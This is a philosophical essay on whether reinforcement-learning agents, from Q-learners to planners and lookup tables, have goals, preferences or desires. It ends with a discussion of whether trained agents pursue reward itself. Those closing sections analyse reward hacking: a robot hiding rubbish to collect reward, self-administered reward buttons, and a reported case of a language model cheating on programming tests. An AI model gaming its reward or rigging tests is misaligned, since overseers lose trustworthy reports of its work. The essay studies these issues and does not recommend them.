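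Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that does not follow from needing one. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts. In the same way, an agent's MEG has a definite value once someone has chosen the variables. MEG therefore falls short of the objective measure that Rajcic and Søgaard say does not exist, but it is not just a matter of taste. The analogy is imperfect, though, because physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has given such a rule for goals.

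### Means and ends

Even when an agent clearly has a goal, its behaviour may not show which outcomes it wants for their own sake. In the maze with cheese at B, the agent goes left, reaches B and eats. It might want the cheese, or it might just want to be at B. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one. They call such earlier outcomes pseudo-terminal goals, because the agent pursues them as consistently as if it wanted them for their own sake.

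*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how an AI system can misjudge what people want when it learns from their choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

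A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare two short sequences of events by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where each sequence ends, which is the further reward they expect from there. They prove that the method then learns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward, if it gets unlimited comparisons between single steps with the same starting point and these comparisons connect all the states.

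They use an example with three states to show how much harm this can do. The first state gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. It leads to a middle state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on. The last state gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the first. Suppose the large reward is 1,000 and each attempt to leave the first state succeeds 1% of the time. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

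If the first state's value is set to 0, the middle state's value is about 979 and the last state's is about 990. To a system that treats these values as rewards, staying in the middle state seems to earn 979 per step, while going round seems to earn only about 19. So it stays there forever and actually receives −1 at every step, the worst result possible. The person never wanted the middle state for its own sake, but her choices made it look almost as good as the last one.

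This result depends on the learning method's false assumption about how people choose. A method that accounted for people's expectations might do better, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that it could always separate means from ends perfectly. Changing the options could also help. If Alice could have ice cream as healthy as the vegetables, her choice would be better evidence of which she enjoys more.

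### When a wall moves

In the tree-shaped maze, a trained Q-learning agent and a planner that seek the same cell make the same 20 moves, so they get the same odds of 44 billion to 1 and the same MEG. Orseau and colleagues' method could hardly distinguish them either, because it calculates the value of every action in every position and assumes that a goal-seeking agent usually takes the best one. A trained Q-learning agent that still explores fits this description exactly.

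Now suppose someone moves a wall so that there is still one route between any two cells, but the best move changes in five of the 20 cells. The planner receives the new map. The observer switches off the Q-learning agent's learning and again notes each agent's first move from every cell. The planner makes the best move from all 20 cells, while the Q-learning agent repeats its old moves, five of which are now wrong.

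The Q-learning agent's behaviour now fits a better explanation than a goal, which is that it repeats whatever it did before. This predicts all 20 of its moves but fails for the planner. A goal still explains the Q-learning agent's behaviour better than arbitrary moves do, by more than 500 to 1, because 15 correct moves out of 20 are far more than chance would produce. Spoiling the cheese is another change of this kind. Some definitions of agency also depend on whether the agent would have learned to act differently if its actions had had different effects during training.

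MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the situations an agent meets. They suggest that changing those situations might separate true goals, which would still predict behaviour, from spurious ones that only fit behaviour in the original situations. Such changes make behavioural tests much stronger, but each test covers only some changes, and a rule can contain a response to every change tested.

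### A table that copies a planner

If the 25 cells form a square, a wall could stand in any of 40 places between neighbouring cells, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, layouts. A table made like the tic-tac-toe one, by running the planner from every cell of every layout, would have about 27 trillion entries. An agent that could see the layout and look up each move in this table would respond to a moved wall exactly as the planner does, but without predicting any outcomes. Doubling the table would let it respond to spoiled cheese in the same way.

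In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. He imagined programmers recording every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. When a person types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Each time the person replies, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. It would respond sensibly to anything a person typed in that hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same method could work for a robot's whole behaviour, since an intelligent being's senses could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a limited time.

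Block considers the objection that the machine is impossible. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation might need 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that defining intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

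*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. A similar reply about the maze would be that some further change must expose the table. A 26th cell would do so, because the table has no entries for it. But the planner also has limits, such as how large a map its memory can hold. A table covering every maze up to that size would match the planner on every maze it can handle. Block similarly answers the objection that his machine can converse only for a fixed time by pointing out that people cannot converse forever either.

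His argument is about intelligence, but a similar choice arises for goals. If the table with 27 trillion entries has the goal of reaching a cell, then having a goal doesn't require representing that cell as an outcome or predicting how to get there. Dennett's test supports this answer, because describing the agent by its goal becomes more useful as the table gets longer. If the table has no such goal but the planner does, then no purely behavioural definition can be right, because the two behave in the same way. A definition that excludes the table would need a condition on how the agent produces its behaviour.

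Behaviour can still be very good evidence about that process. An observer who sees an agent find the best route through a hundred unfamiliar layouts has reason to think that it plans, because hardly anyone would build a table of 27 trillion entries. Block's argument shows only that the same behaviour is possible in principle without planning, so it doesn't undermine this inference.

The argument also does not settle whether a Q-learning agent has goals. Block objects that the conversation machine's clever remarks are its programmers' own. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he allows that a machine could be intelligent in its own right if its makers gave it ways to learn and solve problems. The planner worked out the entries in the copied maze table, so Block could credit the table's success to the planner. A Q-learning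 agent trained on all the layouts, however, could have the same policy without copying anyone, because it would have learned its action values from its own successes and failures.

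## Are stored action values preferences?

A Q-learning agent's values are its own in the sense that its successes and failures produced them. In the maze, the trained agent has a value of 9 for going left to the cheese and 3.6 for going right to the water, and it goes left because 9 is higher. It is natural to describe this as preferring to go left. The main objection is that a preference has to be for some outcome, and the agent doesn't represent any outcome of going left.

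### Values as tools for choosing

David Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) defines preferences as internal states that represent the expected values of states, of actions, or of actions in particular states. The abstract of the version published in 2021 mentions only the values of available actions, given the situation the agent detects. On either definition, an agent must have internal states that represent value and use them to choose, so consistent choices alone are not enough. The agent need not be conscious of these states or able to give reasons, so preferences in this sense require less than desires do.

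Spurrett thinks such states evolved because choosing efficiently is hard. An animal cannot use the same legs to approach food and to flee, and its options differ in the food, water, danger and lost time they bring. Valuing them all on a single scale lets it compare them. Suppose a predator sometimes waits at B, and meeting it brings a reward of −50 instead of the cheese. If this happens on one visit in a thousand, going left is worth about 8.9, still far more than going right. If it happens on one visit in five, going left is worth −1.8. An animal whose fear of predators always overrode its hunger would go right in both cases. In the first case it would miss a lot of cheese, which is the kind of loss Spurrett says fixed priorities cause.

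A Q-learning agent's action values are internal numbers that estimate how much reward each action will bring. The agent chooses by comparing them, which is efficient because the values identify the best policy once learning is complete. They therefore fit the definition of preferences. Spurrett reaches the same conclusion in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, where he calls model-free learning "a kind of existence proof" that preferences can be useful to an agent that has nothing like beliefs about how its world works. He adds that this proof needs careful handling, because programmers often give these agents information they would otherwise have to perceive. A chess program, for example, may simply receive the position of every piece.

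The most questionable step in the argument is the claim that the numbers represent value. An agent with random starting numbers might have 0.3 for Left and 0.1 for Right before it had ever moved. It would go left, but 0.3 would not be an estimate of anything. Spurrett says that his argument would survive if the numbers were said to "track" value instead of representing it, but an untrained number doesn't track value either. The argument is much stronger for a trained agent, whose numbers depend on the rewards it has received.

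His definition does exclude some systems. The sensor that fires a car's airbag has no preferences, because its signal doesn't stand for a value and nothing compares it with an alternative. Some sea slugs will eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that stops them from eating, which protects the eggs. They stop because one process switches off another, not because they give their own eggs a low value. Herring gulls, by contrast, favour some eggs over others when they brood, depending on size, shape, colour and position.

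On this view, preferences don't have to be learned. Spurrett says that an agent born with a fixed ranking of its available actions would be "close enough" to having preferences. If a Q-learning agent has preferences and the egg-rolling goose doesn't, that would be because the agent has a value for each alternative, not because it learned those values.

Spurrett also claims that learning from reward is impossible without preferences, and he takes such learning in bees, crabs and octopuses as a sign that these animals have preferences. The claim about learning is too strong, because some learning programs adjust their tendencies to act directly after each reward and never store an expected value. Researchers also disagree about whether brains store such values. Spurrett describes experiments in which cells that control a monkey's eye movements were more active when the movement would bring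 more juice. But the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that brains do not represent value on a common scale at all, even though the activity of many neurons varies with value. If so, a Q-learning program would fit Spurrett's definition better than a monkey does.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defends the common scale against such criticisms. He distinguishes scales an agent uses to choose from scales it uses to learn. A Q-learning agent uses value for both. An agent with a learned policy table may have used value in training, but it doesn't use value to choose.

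### The demand for an outcome

The philosopher Kim Sterelny set a stricter standard in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) explains that Sterelny contrasts preferences with drives. A drive such as thirst signals that the body has moved away from its proper state. A preference represents a state of the outside world that the animal aims at, and lets the animal work out how to reach it. Sterelny finds the clearest cases in games like bridge and chess. He also distinguishes having preferences from tracking how valuable different states are, which is roughly what a Q-learning agent does. Its action values are therefore not preferences in his sense, and they aren't drives either, because they don't signal a bodily need.

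This distinction matters partly because some ends are too varied for a drive. The blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005) gives Sterelny's example of social status among primates. No sight or sound is common to all the situations that raise an animal's status, so the animal can pursue status only if it can represent what those situations have in common. A Q-table agent could learn a high value for each situation separately, but it would have to start from scratch with every new one.

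Sterelny thinks that most animals manage without preferences. He argues that the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so signals of hunger and thirst should be reliable, and a fixed order of priority among drives can then usually determine what the animal does. Spurrett replies that internal signals can mislead even without deception. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors that evolved to detect sugar. Spurrett also argues that even perfect signals wouldn't determine what an animal should do, because several actions can meet the same need. A cold animal could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has different drawbacks.

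Spurrett's main objection is that Sterelny is trying to explain the wrong thing. He thinks the core of the ordinary idea of desire is strength of motivation. When an agent can do only one of two things, it does the one it wants more. On his view, preferences represent reward, not states of the world. Planning lets an agent simulate what leads to what, but the agent evaluates the results with the same sensitivity to reward that it had before it could plan.

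Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, also doubts that drives and preferences differ in kind. He considers four advantages that Sterelny attributes to preferences:

- **Freedom from immediate feeling.** Sterelny thinks that preferences can motivate without the rewarding sensation that comes from satisfying a drive. Papineau cites a patient known as Elliott, who had lost the ability to react emotionally and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. Sophisticated preferences apparently need feelings too.
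- **Aims in the outside world.** Papineau replies that a male animal's sex drive already has one, which is to fertilise eggs and not just to lower a hormone level.
- **New wants.** Many birds and mammals can acquire these. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark.
- **Several motives at once.** Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, which suggests that they want both to mate and to avoid detection. Papineau expects this in any animal whose motives don't require incompatible actions. When they do, one motive has to win, whatever kind of motive it is.

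He concludes that humans can value more things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation. By the same reasoning, the Q-learning agent in the maze would lack knowledge of where its actions lead, rather than a kind of motivation. His first reply gives less support to the idea that the agent has preferences, since the agent presumably feels nothing, although unlike Elliott it has no difficulty choosing.

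Spurrett and Sterelny agree about much of this. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett accepts that an agent can represent the values of actions without representing goals, and he suspects that he and Sterelny partly mean different things by "preference". The Q-learning agent's preference for going left is still odd. Someone who prefers walking to cycling may enjoy walking for its own sake or want the exercise. The agent gets no reward for the move itself, so it doesn't prefer the move for its own sake, and it doesn't represent the cheese as the result of going left. It has an instrumental preference without a represented end. In the second world, where going left brings a reward of 9 immediately, the same number stands for a move that is rewarding in itself. Strength of motivation is the same in both worlds, so it cannot capture this difference.

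### When Left is blocked

A Q-learning agent also differs from an agent that has only a policy table. Suppose A has a third passage, Up, that leads to crumbs with a reward of 1, so Up has a value of 0.9. A gate then closes across the left passage, making Left unavailable. The Q-learning agent compares the remaining values, 3.6 for Right and 0.9 for Up, and goes right. The policy table lists only Left for A, so the other agent has no available action to select. A programmer could make that agent choose at random in such cases, but then it would go to the crumbs half the time.

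This is good evidence that the Q-learning agent has a ranking and not just a favourite, but it doesn't show that the ranking needs numbers. A table that listed "Left, then Right, then Up" would also pass the test, and it would hold an ordinal preference. The numbers also show how much better one action is than another. We can use them to work out that the reward from the cheese would have to fall below 4 before going right became better, which we couldn't work out from the ordered list.

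Passing the test doesn't show that the agent ranks its actions by value, either. In Miller and colleagues' theory of habit, each action has a strength that depends only on how often the agent has taken it. Suppose an experimenter had often forced such an agent to go up and rarely to go right. With Left blocked, it would go up, where the crumbs are. The agent's ranking guides its choice, but the ranking is not a preference on Spurrett's definition, because the strengths don't represent value.

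The agent must also detect that Left is unavailable. Suppose someone walls up the left passage but Left stays on the list. The agent walks into the wall, receives no reward and remains at A, where its highest entry is still Left's. The new estimate is therefore 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the entry falls only from 9 to 8.55. Each further collision takes off another 5%, so the agent walks into the wall 18 times before it goes right. A person would give up much sooner, without necessarily having a stronger preference for the water over the crumbs, because she would realise that the wall was going to stay there.

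### A ranking of places

The Q-table also ranks places, since the best entry at B is 10 and the best entry at C is 4. One might therefore say that the agent prefers being at B, and the 2018 version of Spurrett's definition allows for preferences between states. But the agent can't use this ranking when it chooses at A. As Spurrett points out, a model-free agent doesn't represent how states follow from actions, so it can't evaluate later states.

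Suppose we put the agent in a new room, D, with one door to B and another to C. Both entries for D are still 0, so the agent picks a door at random, even though its table has much higher values for B than for C. A planner with the same values and a map would go to B on its first try.

The ranking affects what the agent learns. A single trip through the door to B is enough to make the agent choose that door the next time, just as one accidental shake of the tree was enough for the primate. Arriving at B works much like reaching the landmark in Papineau's example. Once an animal values the landmark, reaching it can strengthen other behaviour, even when no food follows. This gives some support to the claim that the agent values being at B.

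But the ranking of places has no effect on the agent's choices once learning stops. If we subtract 9 from both entries at A, Left has 0 and Right has −5.4, and the agent still goes left. We could put the places in any order by adding one number to every entry at A, another to every entry at B, and so on, without changing any choice, because the agent only compares entries within a place. If a preference is a ranking that guides choice, a trained agent that has stopped learning prefers Left to Right at A but has no preference between B and C.

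Spurrett could reply that the agent needs only a map to use this ranking, since the planner in room D uses the same values. That supports his view that planning adds representation, not a new kind of motivation, but it doesn't show that the agent already prefers B. A person may need only to learn that she can choose between two holidays to form a preference between them, but the agent could never represent any choice it faces as one between B and C.

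### Are the preferences consistent?

Theories of rational choice usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. They are transitive if an agent that ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. A Q-learning agent's ranking of the actions in any one state has both properties because it orders them by their stored values, which are numbers. At A, for example, it can't rank Left above Right, Right above Up and Up above Left.

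People and other animals may not be able to compare all their options. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, question whether people have a common scale for comparing everything they choose between. Spurrett describes an animal that might have finely graded preferences among foods but switch between feeding and other activities without comparing their values. He treats completeness and consistency as matters of degree, so such an animal can still have preferences. The Q-table's completeness is weak evidence that the agent has preferences, because two entries of 0 could mean that the agent has found both actions equally worthless or that it has tried neither.

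A Q-learning agent also doesn't change how it ranks two rewards just because they get closer. In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Nora Heinzelmann describes someone who resolves to skip dessert so that she will sleep well, then orders it at dinner. As the dessert gets closer, its value to her rises faster than the value of sleep. This can't happen to a Q-learning agent, because it uses the same discount factor for every reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps after a reward of 8 is worth slightly more, because 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. Moving both rewards further into the future multiplies their values by the same number, so their order stays the same.

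However, conflicts can arise between states. Suppose the agent can leave B or C without eating or drinking, which ends the run with a reward of 0. An experimenter repeats the devaluation test with cheese so bad that eating it gives a reward of −5. After two tastes at B, the value of eating has fallen from 10 to −1.25, so the agent would rather leave than eat, but it still goes left when it returns to A.

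| Place | What the agent does | What this looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goes left instead of right | It prefers cheese to water |
| C | Drinks instead of leaving | It prefers water to nothing |
| B | Leaves instead of eating | It prefers nothing to cheese |

These preferences form a circle, and so aren't transitive, if they are between outcomes, but not if they are between actions, because going left and eating the cheese are different actions with separate values. The conflict lasts only two runs, after which the value of going left has fallen below 3.6. It also can't occur in a finished table, where the value of every action agrees with the values of the states it leads to.

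People sometimes walk to the kitchen for food they turn out not to want, and nobody concludes from this that they have no preferences. So the circle alone doesn't show that the agent has none, even if preferences must concern outcomes. But unlike the agent, a person who knew the food had spoiled, and remembered where she was going, could work out before she set off that she shouldn't go.

### Desire as reward, desire as value

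Desire usually seems to require more than preference, but some philosophers define it in terms of reinforcement learning, as Timothy Schroeder did in 2004. Julia Haas explains in an essay for Brains Blog that, for Schroeder, an agent desires something for its own sake when the agent uses its ability to represent that thing to make the thing count as a reward. "Reward" here is a technical term and doesn't mean a prize or a pleasure.

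On this theory, if the maze agent desires anything for its own sake, that desire lies in whatever makes eating the cheese count as a reward of 10, not in the value of 9 for going left. The two worlds with the same Q-table then involve different desires, because going left is itself rewarding in the second world. But a programmer usually calculates the reward in separate code and treats it as part of the environment. So on this theory, the agent seems to desire cheese only if it includes that code and if detecting that it is at B and eating counts as representing the cheese.

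Haas proposes replacing the idea of desire with reward and value. Reward is how desirable something is in itself, and value is the total future reward an agent expects. She thinks the human mind has the habitual and planning systems that Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed, plus a system for inborn approach and withdrawal. As in their theory, the most reliable system takes control, even if another system rates a different action more highly. This explains why someone in bed who judges it better to go to sleep might still get up to brush his teeth out of habit.

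A Q-learning agent resembles the habitual system without a deliberative one. It has rewards and values, so on Haas's proposal there is no further question about whether it has desires. But it can't be weak-willed in her sense, because that requires a deliberative system that conflicts with its habits.

Sripada's "valuationist" model of human agency, published in 2025, gives reward and value different roles. His later lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describe the reward function as capturing an agent's "aims", the things it seeks for their own sake. Action values only predict future reward. If the reward function favours cheese over grapes, an agent with accurate values that makes no mistakes will always choose the actions that lead to cheese. The term "aims" is generous for the maze agent, because the agent can fit this description without representing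 the reward function or knowing which actions lead to cheese.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts desires on the other side of the learning process. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he uses "desires" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration. His examples include wanting to get out of debt, being unable to resist a cigarette and liking a song. He avoids "goal" and "utility" because those words suggest that desires are consistent and concern only future states. Someone can desire to start the day early and also to keep her head on the pillow.

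Byrnes argues that desires are real parts of the process that produces behaviour, not just an observer's description of it. He pictures a learning system as an agent with desires, plus a "little demon" that edits those desires. If the agent gives some situation 10 points of desire but the actual reward is −5, the demon reduces the mismatch by lowering the desire. The agent itself doesn't have to want reward. In a Q-learning agent, the update rule would be the demon, the temporal-difference error would be the mismatch, and the action values would be the desires.

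Byrnes is writing about agents that plan with a model, so applying his definition to Q-learning stretches it. The Q-learning agent considers going right only in the sense that it reads the number 3.6 and finds it smaller than 9. An agent with a policy table doesn't even make that comparison, so it would have no desires under this definition.

These accounts disagree about an agent that goes left to spoiled cheese. For Schroeder, the agent no longer desires the cheese, because eating it has stopped being rewarding, and it goes left because of an outdated expectation. For Byrnes, it still has a desire to go left, which the demon has not yet corrected. They would also disagree about an agent whose learning someone has permanently switched off. Its action values still determine what it does, so it keeps its desires in Byrnes's sense. But Schroeder's theory requires that something count as a reward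 for the agent, and it is hard to see how anything could when nothing can change its action values.

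## Does training on a reward give an agent a goal?

A programmer who sets a reward of 10 for eating the cheese may say that she has given the agent the goal of eating it. Many reinforcement-learning researchers talk this way, and the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, seems to support them. Under this hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time.

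### From goals to rewards

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in the field use the word "goal" in two ways. A goal can be getting as much reward as possible, or it can be a concrete accomplishment such as grasping a spoon or reaching the refrigerator. In the maze, the first kind of goal is maximising discounted reward and the second is eating the cheese. The same behaviour achieves both until the maze contains something more rewarding than the cheese.

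*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to be true, without confirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain the result in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that having a goal means ranking possible outcomes, and that a reward captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as the outcomes they bring about. Then some reward captures the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns delay.

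These axioms exclude some goals that people seem to have. Completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable, but Abel and colleagues point out that people may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a reward of 0, the first choice implies that the reward for $3,000 is more than 0.8 times the reward for $4,000, and the second implies that it is less. Many people would make both choices, but no rewards fit both.

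*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also argues against relying on a single number, in reply to researchers who prefer a single number to methods that keep several objectives separate. Abel and colleagues are more cautious, and want researchers to notice what they give up when they write a goal as a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Even if every goal could be written as a reward, as in the hypothesis, an agent trained on that reward might not have the goal. The programmer's claim about the cheese is justified only if training on a reward gives an agent the corresponding goal. Her reward favours cheese over water, but an agent that never explores may keep going to the water for the rest of its life.

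### Butlin's argument from history

Butlin argues that training on a reward does give an agent goals, because of how the training shapes what the agent does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action, on which a system's output is an action only if three conditions hold:

1. Some internal state of the system tends to occur when a certain feature is present in its surroundings.
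2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state and the feature go together.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and amounts to a belief that they are there. Dennett asked why evolution or design could not make a state represent something, as learning does. One answer is that thermostats would then count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in high summer. Butlin finds this answer incomplete but accepts that learning is required.

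His objection is that an image classifier also meets Dretske's conditions. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it gives each category a probability for each image, and the training program adjusts the network to make the correct label more likely. Eventually, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside AlexNet, which leads to the output "panda" because it occurred with pictures of pandas during training. By Dretske's conditions, AlexNet acts when it labels a panda. But although it performs a function, as a heart does, it does not seem to pursue anything.

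Q-learning differs from AlexNet's training in two ways. The feedback consists only of the reward the agent received and the state that came next, not the action it should have taken. The agent's outputs also affect its later inputs, whereas AlexNet's label for one image doesn't affect the next image. The maze agent's value for going left rises only because going left takes it to the cheese, so the agent comes to go left because of where that leads.

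Butlin therefore proposes that an agent is anything that produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This process must be influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole run.

The argument that training gives an agent a goal starts from biological functions. On a standard theory, the function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Training likewise preserves whatever produces good feedback, so the parts of AlexNet have functions too. We can also explain what a whole Q-learning agent does by how this contributes to reward over a run. Butlin thinks that when we explain the agent this way, we attribute a goal to it, and that we can judge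 its actions by whether they help to achieve that goal.

Butlin's notion of a goal is less demanding than the psychologists'. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than from habit. The maze agent that goes left to spoiled cheese fails Dickinson's test, but it has a goal in Butlin's sense because past rewards explain why it goes left.

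An agent can learn without using the next state in its updates. In Monte Carlo control, an agent follows a fixed policy for many runs, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages the results. In the maze, after a single run to the left, the agent would assign going left a value of 9 without using any value for B. Butlin accepts this as enough for agency, because where an action leads still affects the total reward that follows it.

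Some of his other verdicts are harder to accept. He says a planner that receives its model from a programmer is not an agent, because it doesn't learn. This excludes the minimax player, although most people would say it is trying to win at tic-tac-toe. He also denies that programs for bandit problems are generally agents. In a bandit problem, the program repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, such as slot machines, and its choices never change the situation.

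In the second of the two worlds with the same Q-table, going left or right ends the run at once, so choosing at A is much like playing a slot machine. The agent in the first world would then have goals, while the agent in the second might not, even though both ran the same program and ended up with the same numbers. Butlin could reply that the second agent's learning rule would have taken later states into account if its choice had led to any. But then whether an agent has goals would depend on its kind of learning rule rather than on what it has learned from the effects of its actions.

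By the same standard, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs do not affect their inputs during that training. Developers now commonly train such models further with reinforcement learning, and his argument leaves open whether this gives them goals.

### Reward as a shaping signal

If training does give an agent a goal, the goal might be reward itself or something that brought reward, such as cheese. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that it is reward. He gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of these were about pizza and friends, so she becomes more inclined to seek pizza and friends,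 but not necessarily reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button to reward it when it does. The robot later works out what the button does and could press it itself. Turner expects that it would not, because training has strengthened its tendencies to find rubbish and put it away, and pressing the button would not serve them.

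Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object in the environment, training favours seeking reward no more than seeking the target or seeking red things. Natural selection similarly favoured animals that left descendants without making them want descendants.

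This reply is weaker when reward doesn't always match success at the task during training. If the person with the button can't see under the bed, a robot that hides rubbish there may get as much reward as one that clears it away, with less work. Training would then favour attending to what the person rewards over attending to rubbish.

In 2023, Turner added that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act. Q-learning needs separate treatment because its action values are estimates of future reward. If a Q-learning agent has tried both a button that gives a reward of 10 and no cheese, and cheese that gives no reward, it will choose the button. This makes it a reward optimizer under Turner's definition, which does not require the agent to represent reward.

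However, the agent must have tried the button. Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing that a learning agent finds the best policy depend on conditions that real agents don't meet. If drugs on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an agent that met the conditions would end up travelling there to take them. But the conditions include trying every action at least once, and an agent that did this would soon kill itself, so nobody would build a robot to explore that way.

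### The untried lever

Suppose that after the Q-learning agent is trained in the maze, someone adds a lever at A. Pulling it gives a reward of 100 and ends the run. The table gets a new entry for the lever, with a starting value of 0. If the agent doesn't explore, it goes left, because the value for going left is 9. Each run confirms that 9 and leaves the lever's entry at 0, so the agent never pulls the lever.

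| Agent | When it pulls the lever |
|---|---|
| Q-learning agent that never explores | Never |
| Q-learning agent that picks at random one time in ten | On its 30th run, on average, and usually from then on |
| Q-learning agent whose entry for the lever starts at 200 | On the next run, and always from then on |
| Planner that knows what the lever does and values predicted reward | On the next run, and always from then on |
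| Planner that knows what the lever does and values only eating cheese | Never |

The agent that explores has three actions at A, so it pulls the lever by chance on one run in 30. With α = 0.5, a single pull raises the entry from 0 to 50, well above 9. The agent whose entry starts at 200 pulls the lever because of that starting value, which has nothing to do with the reward. The entry then falls towards 100 but stays above 9.

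All five agents face the same rewards, so the reward alone does not determine what they pursue. The two planners also have the same information, but they score outcomes differently, and only one seeks reward.

The first Q-learning agent has no separate desire for reward that information about the lever could combine with, so it differs from an agent that wants reward but doesn't know about the lever. A person may want money and never dig up the treasure under her floor because she doesn't know it's there. If we tell her about it and she digs, we have evidence that she wanted money all along. We can give a planner the equivalent information by adding the lever to its model. In the Q-learning agent, we could change only the lever's entry, and raising that entry above 9 is the same thing as making the agent disposed to pull the lever.

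The lever supports Turner's conclusion, but for a simpler reason than the one he gives for his robot. The robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would not get rid of any rubbish and might even change what the robot cares about. The Q-learning agent leaves the lever alone only because it has not learned what pulling it does. If somebody pulled the lever for the agent once, and the agent learned from the result, it would pull the lever on the next run.

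### When agents do pursue reward

In *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), an online discussion of Turner's essay, the writer Gwern objects that even model-free training can produce a system that pursues reward. He imagines training a simple network to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. Once the network always chooses left, training stops and the levers are swapped, but the network keeps choosing left.

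Gwern then imagines training a network that has a memory and receives the history of its rewards. After the swap, it might choose the wrong lever five times and then switch to the correct one, with no further training. He concludes that this network has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened and to choose the lever that will bring more reward.

Gwern's example shows that one can't infer from a system's training method how the system makes choices. It is weaker evidence that the second network represents reward as something to seek. He notes that a one-line rule about recent rewards could replace the network. A table could also replace it if each state included the last few rewards, with "switch" as the entry for five failures in a row.

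Another contributor gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that is rewarded in training for winning. It simulates possible continuations and favours moves that lead to a high predicted chance of winning. It seems fair to say that such a program pursues reward when it chooses a move. Turner concedes something similar about AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, but he doubts that real agents trained by reinforcement learning come to resemble it.

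A third contributor, who has studied dopamine and decision-making, argues that Turner's claim does not apply to capable agents, because they choose by predicting outcomes. On this view, people optimise for reward, but badly. Most people say they would refuse an "experience machine" offering a lifetime of perfectly rewarding but simulated experiences. The contributor argues that when people picture abandoning those they love, the distress they expect outweighs all the pleasures the machine offers. But someone who cared about her family and not about reward would also refuse, so the refusal doesn't favour either explanation.

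Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to value it to some extent. One reviewer of his essay cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model that sometimes cheated on programming tests, as a real case of reward-seeking. That case is also ambiguous, because a model that cheats may be trying to make the tests pass, which accompanied reward in training, without caring whether reward follows.

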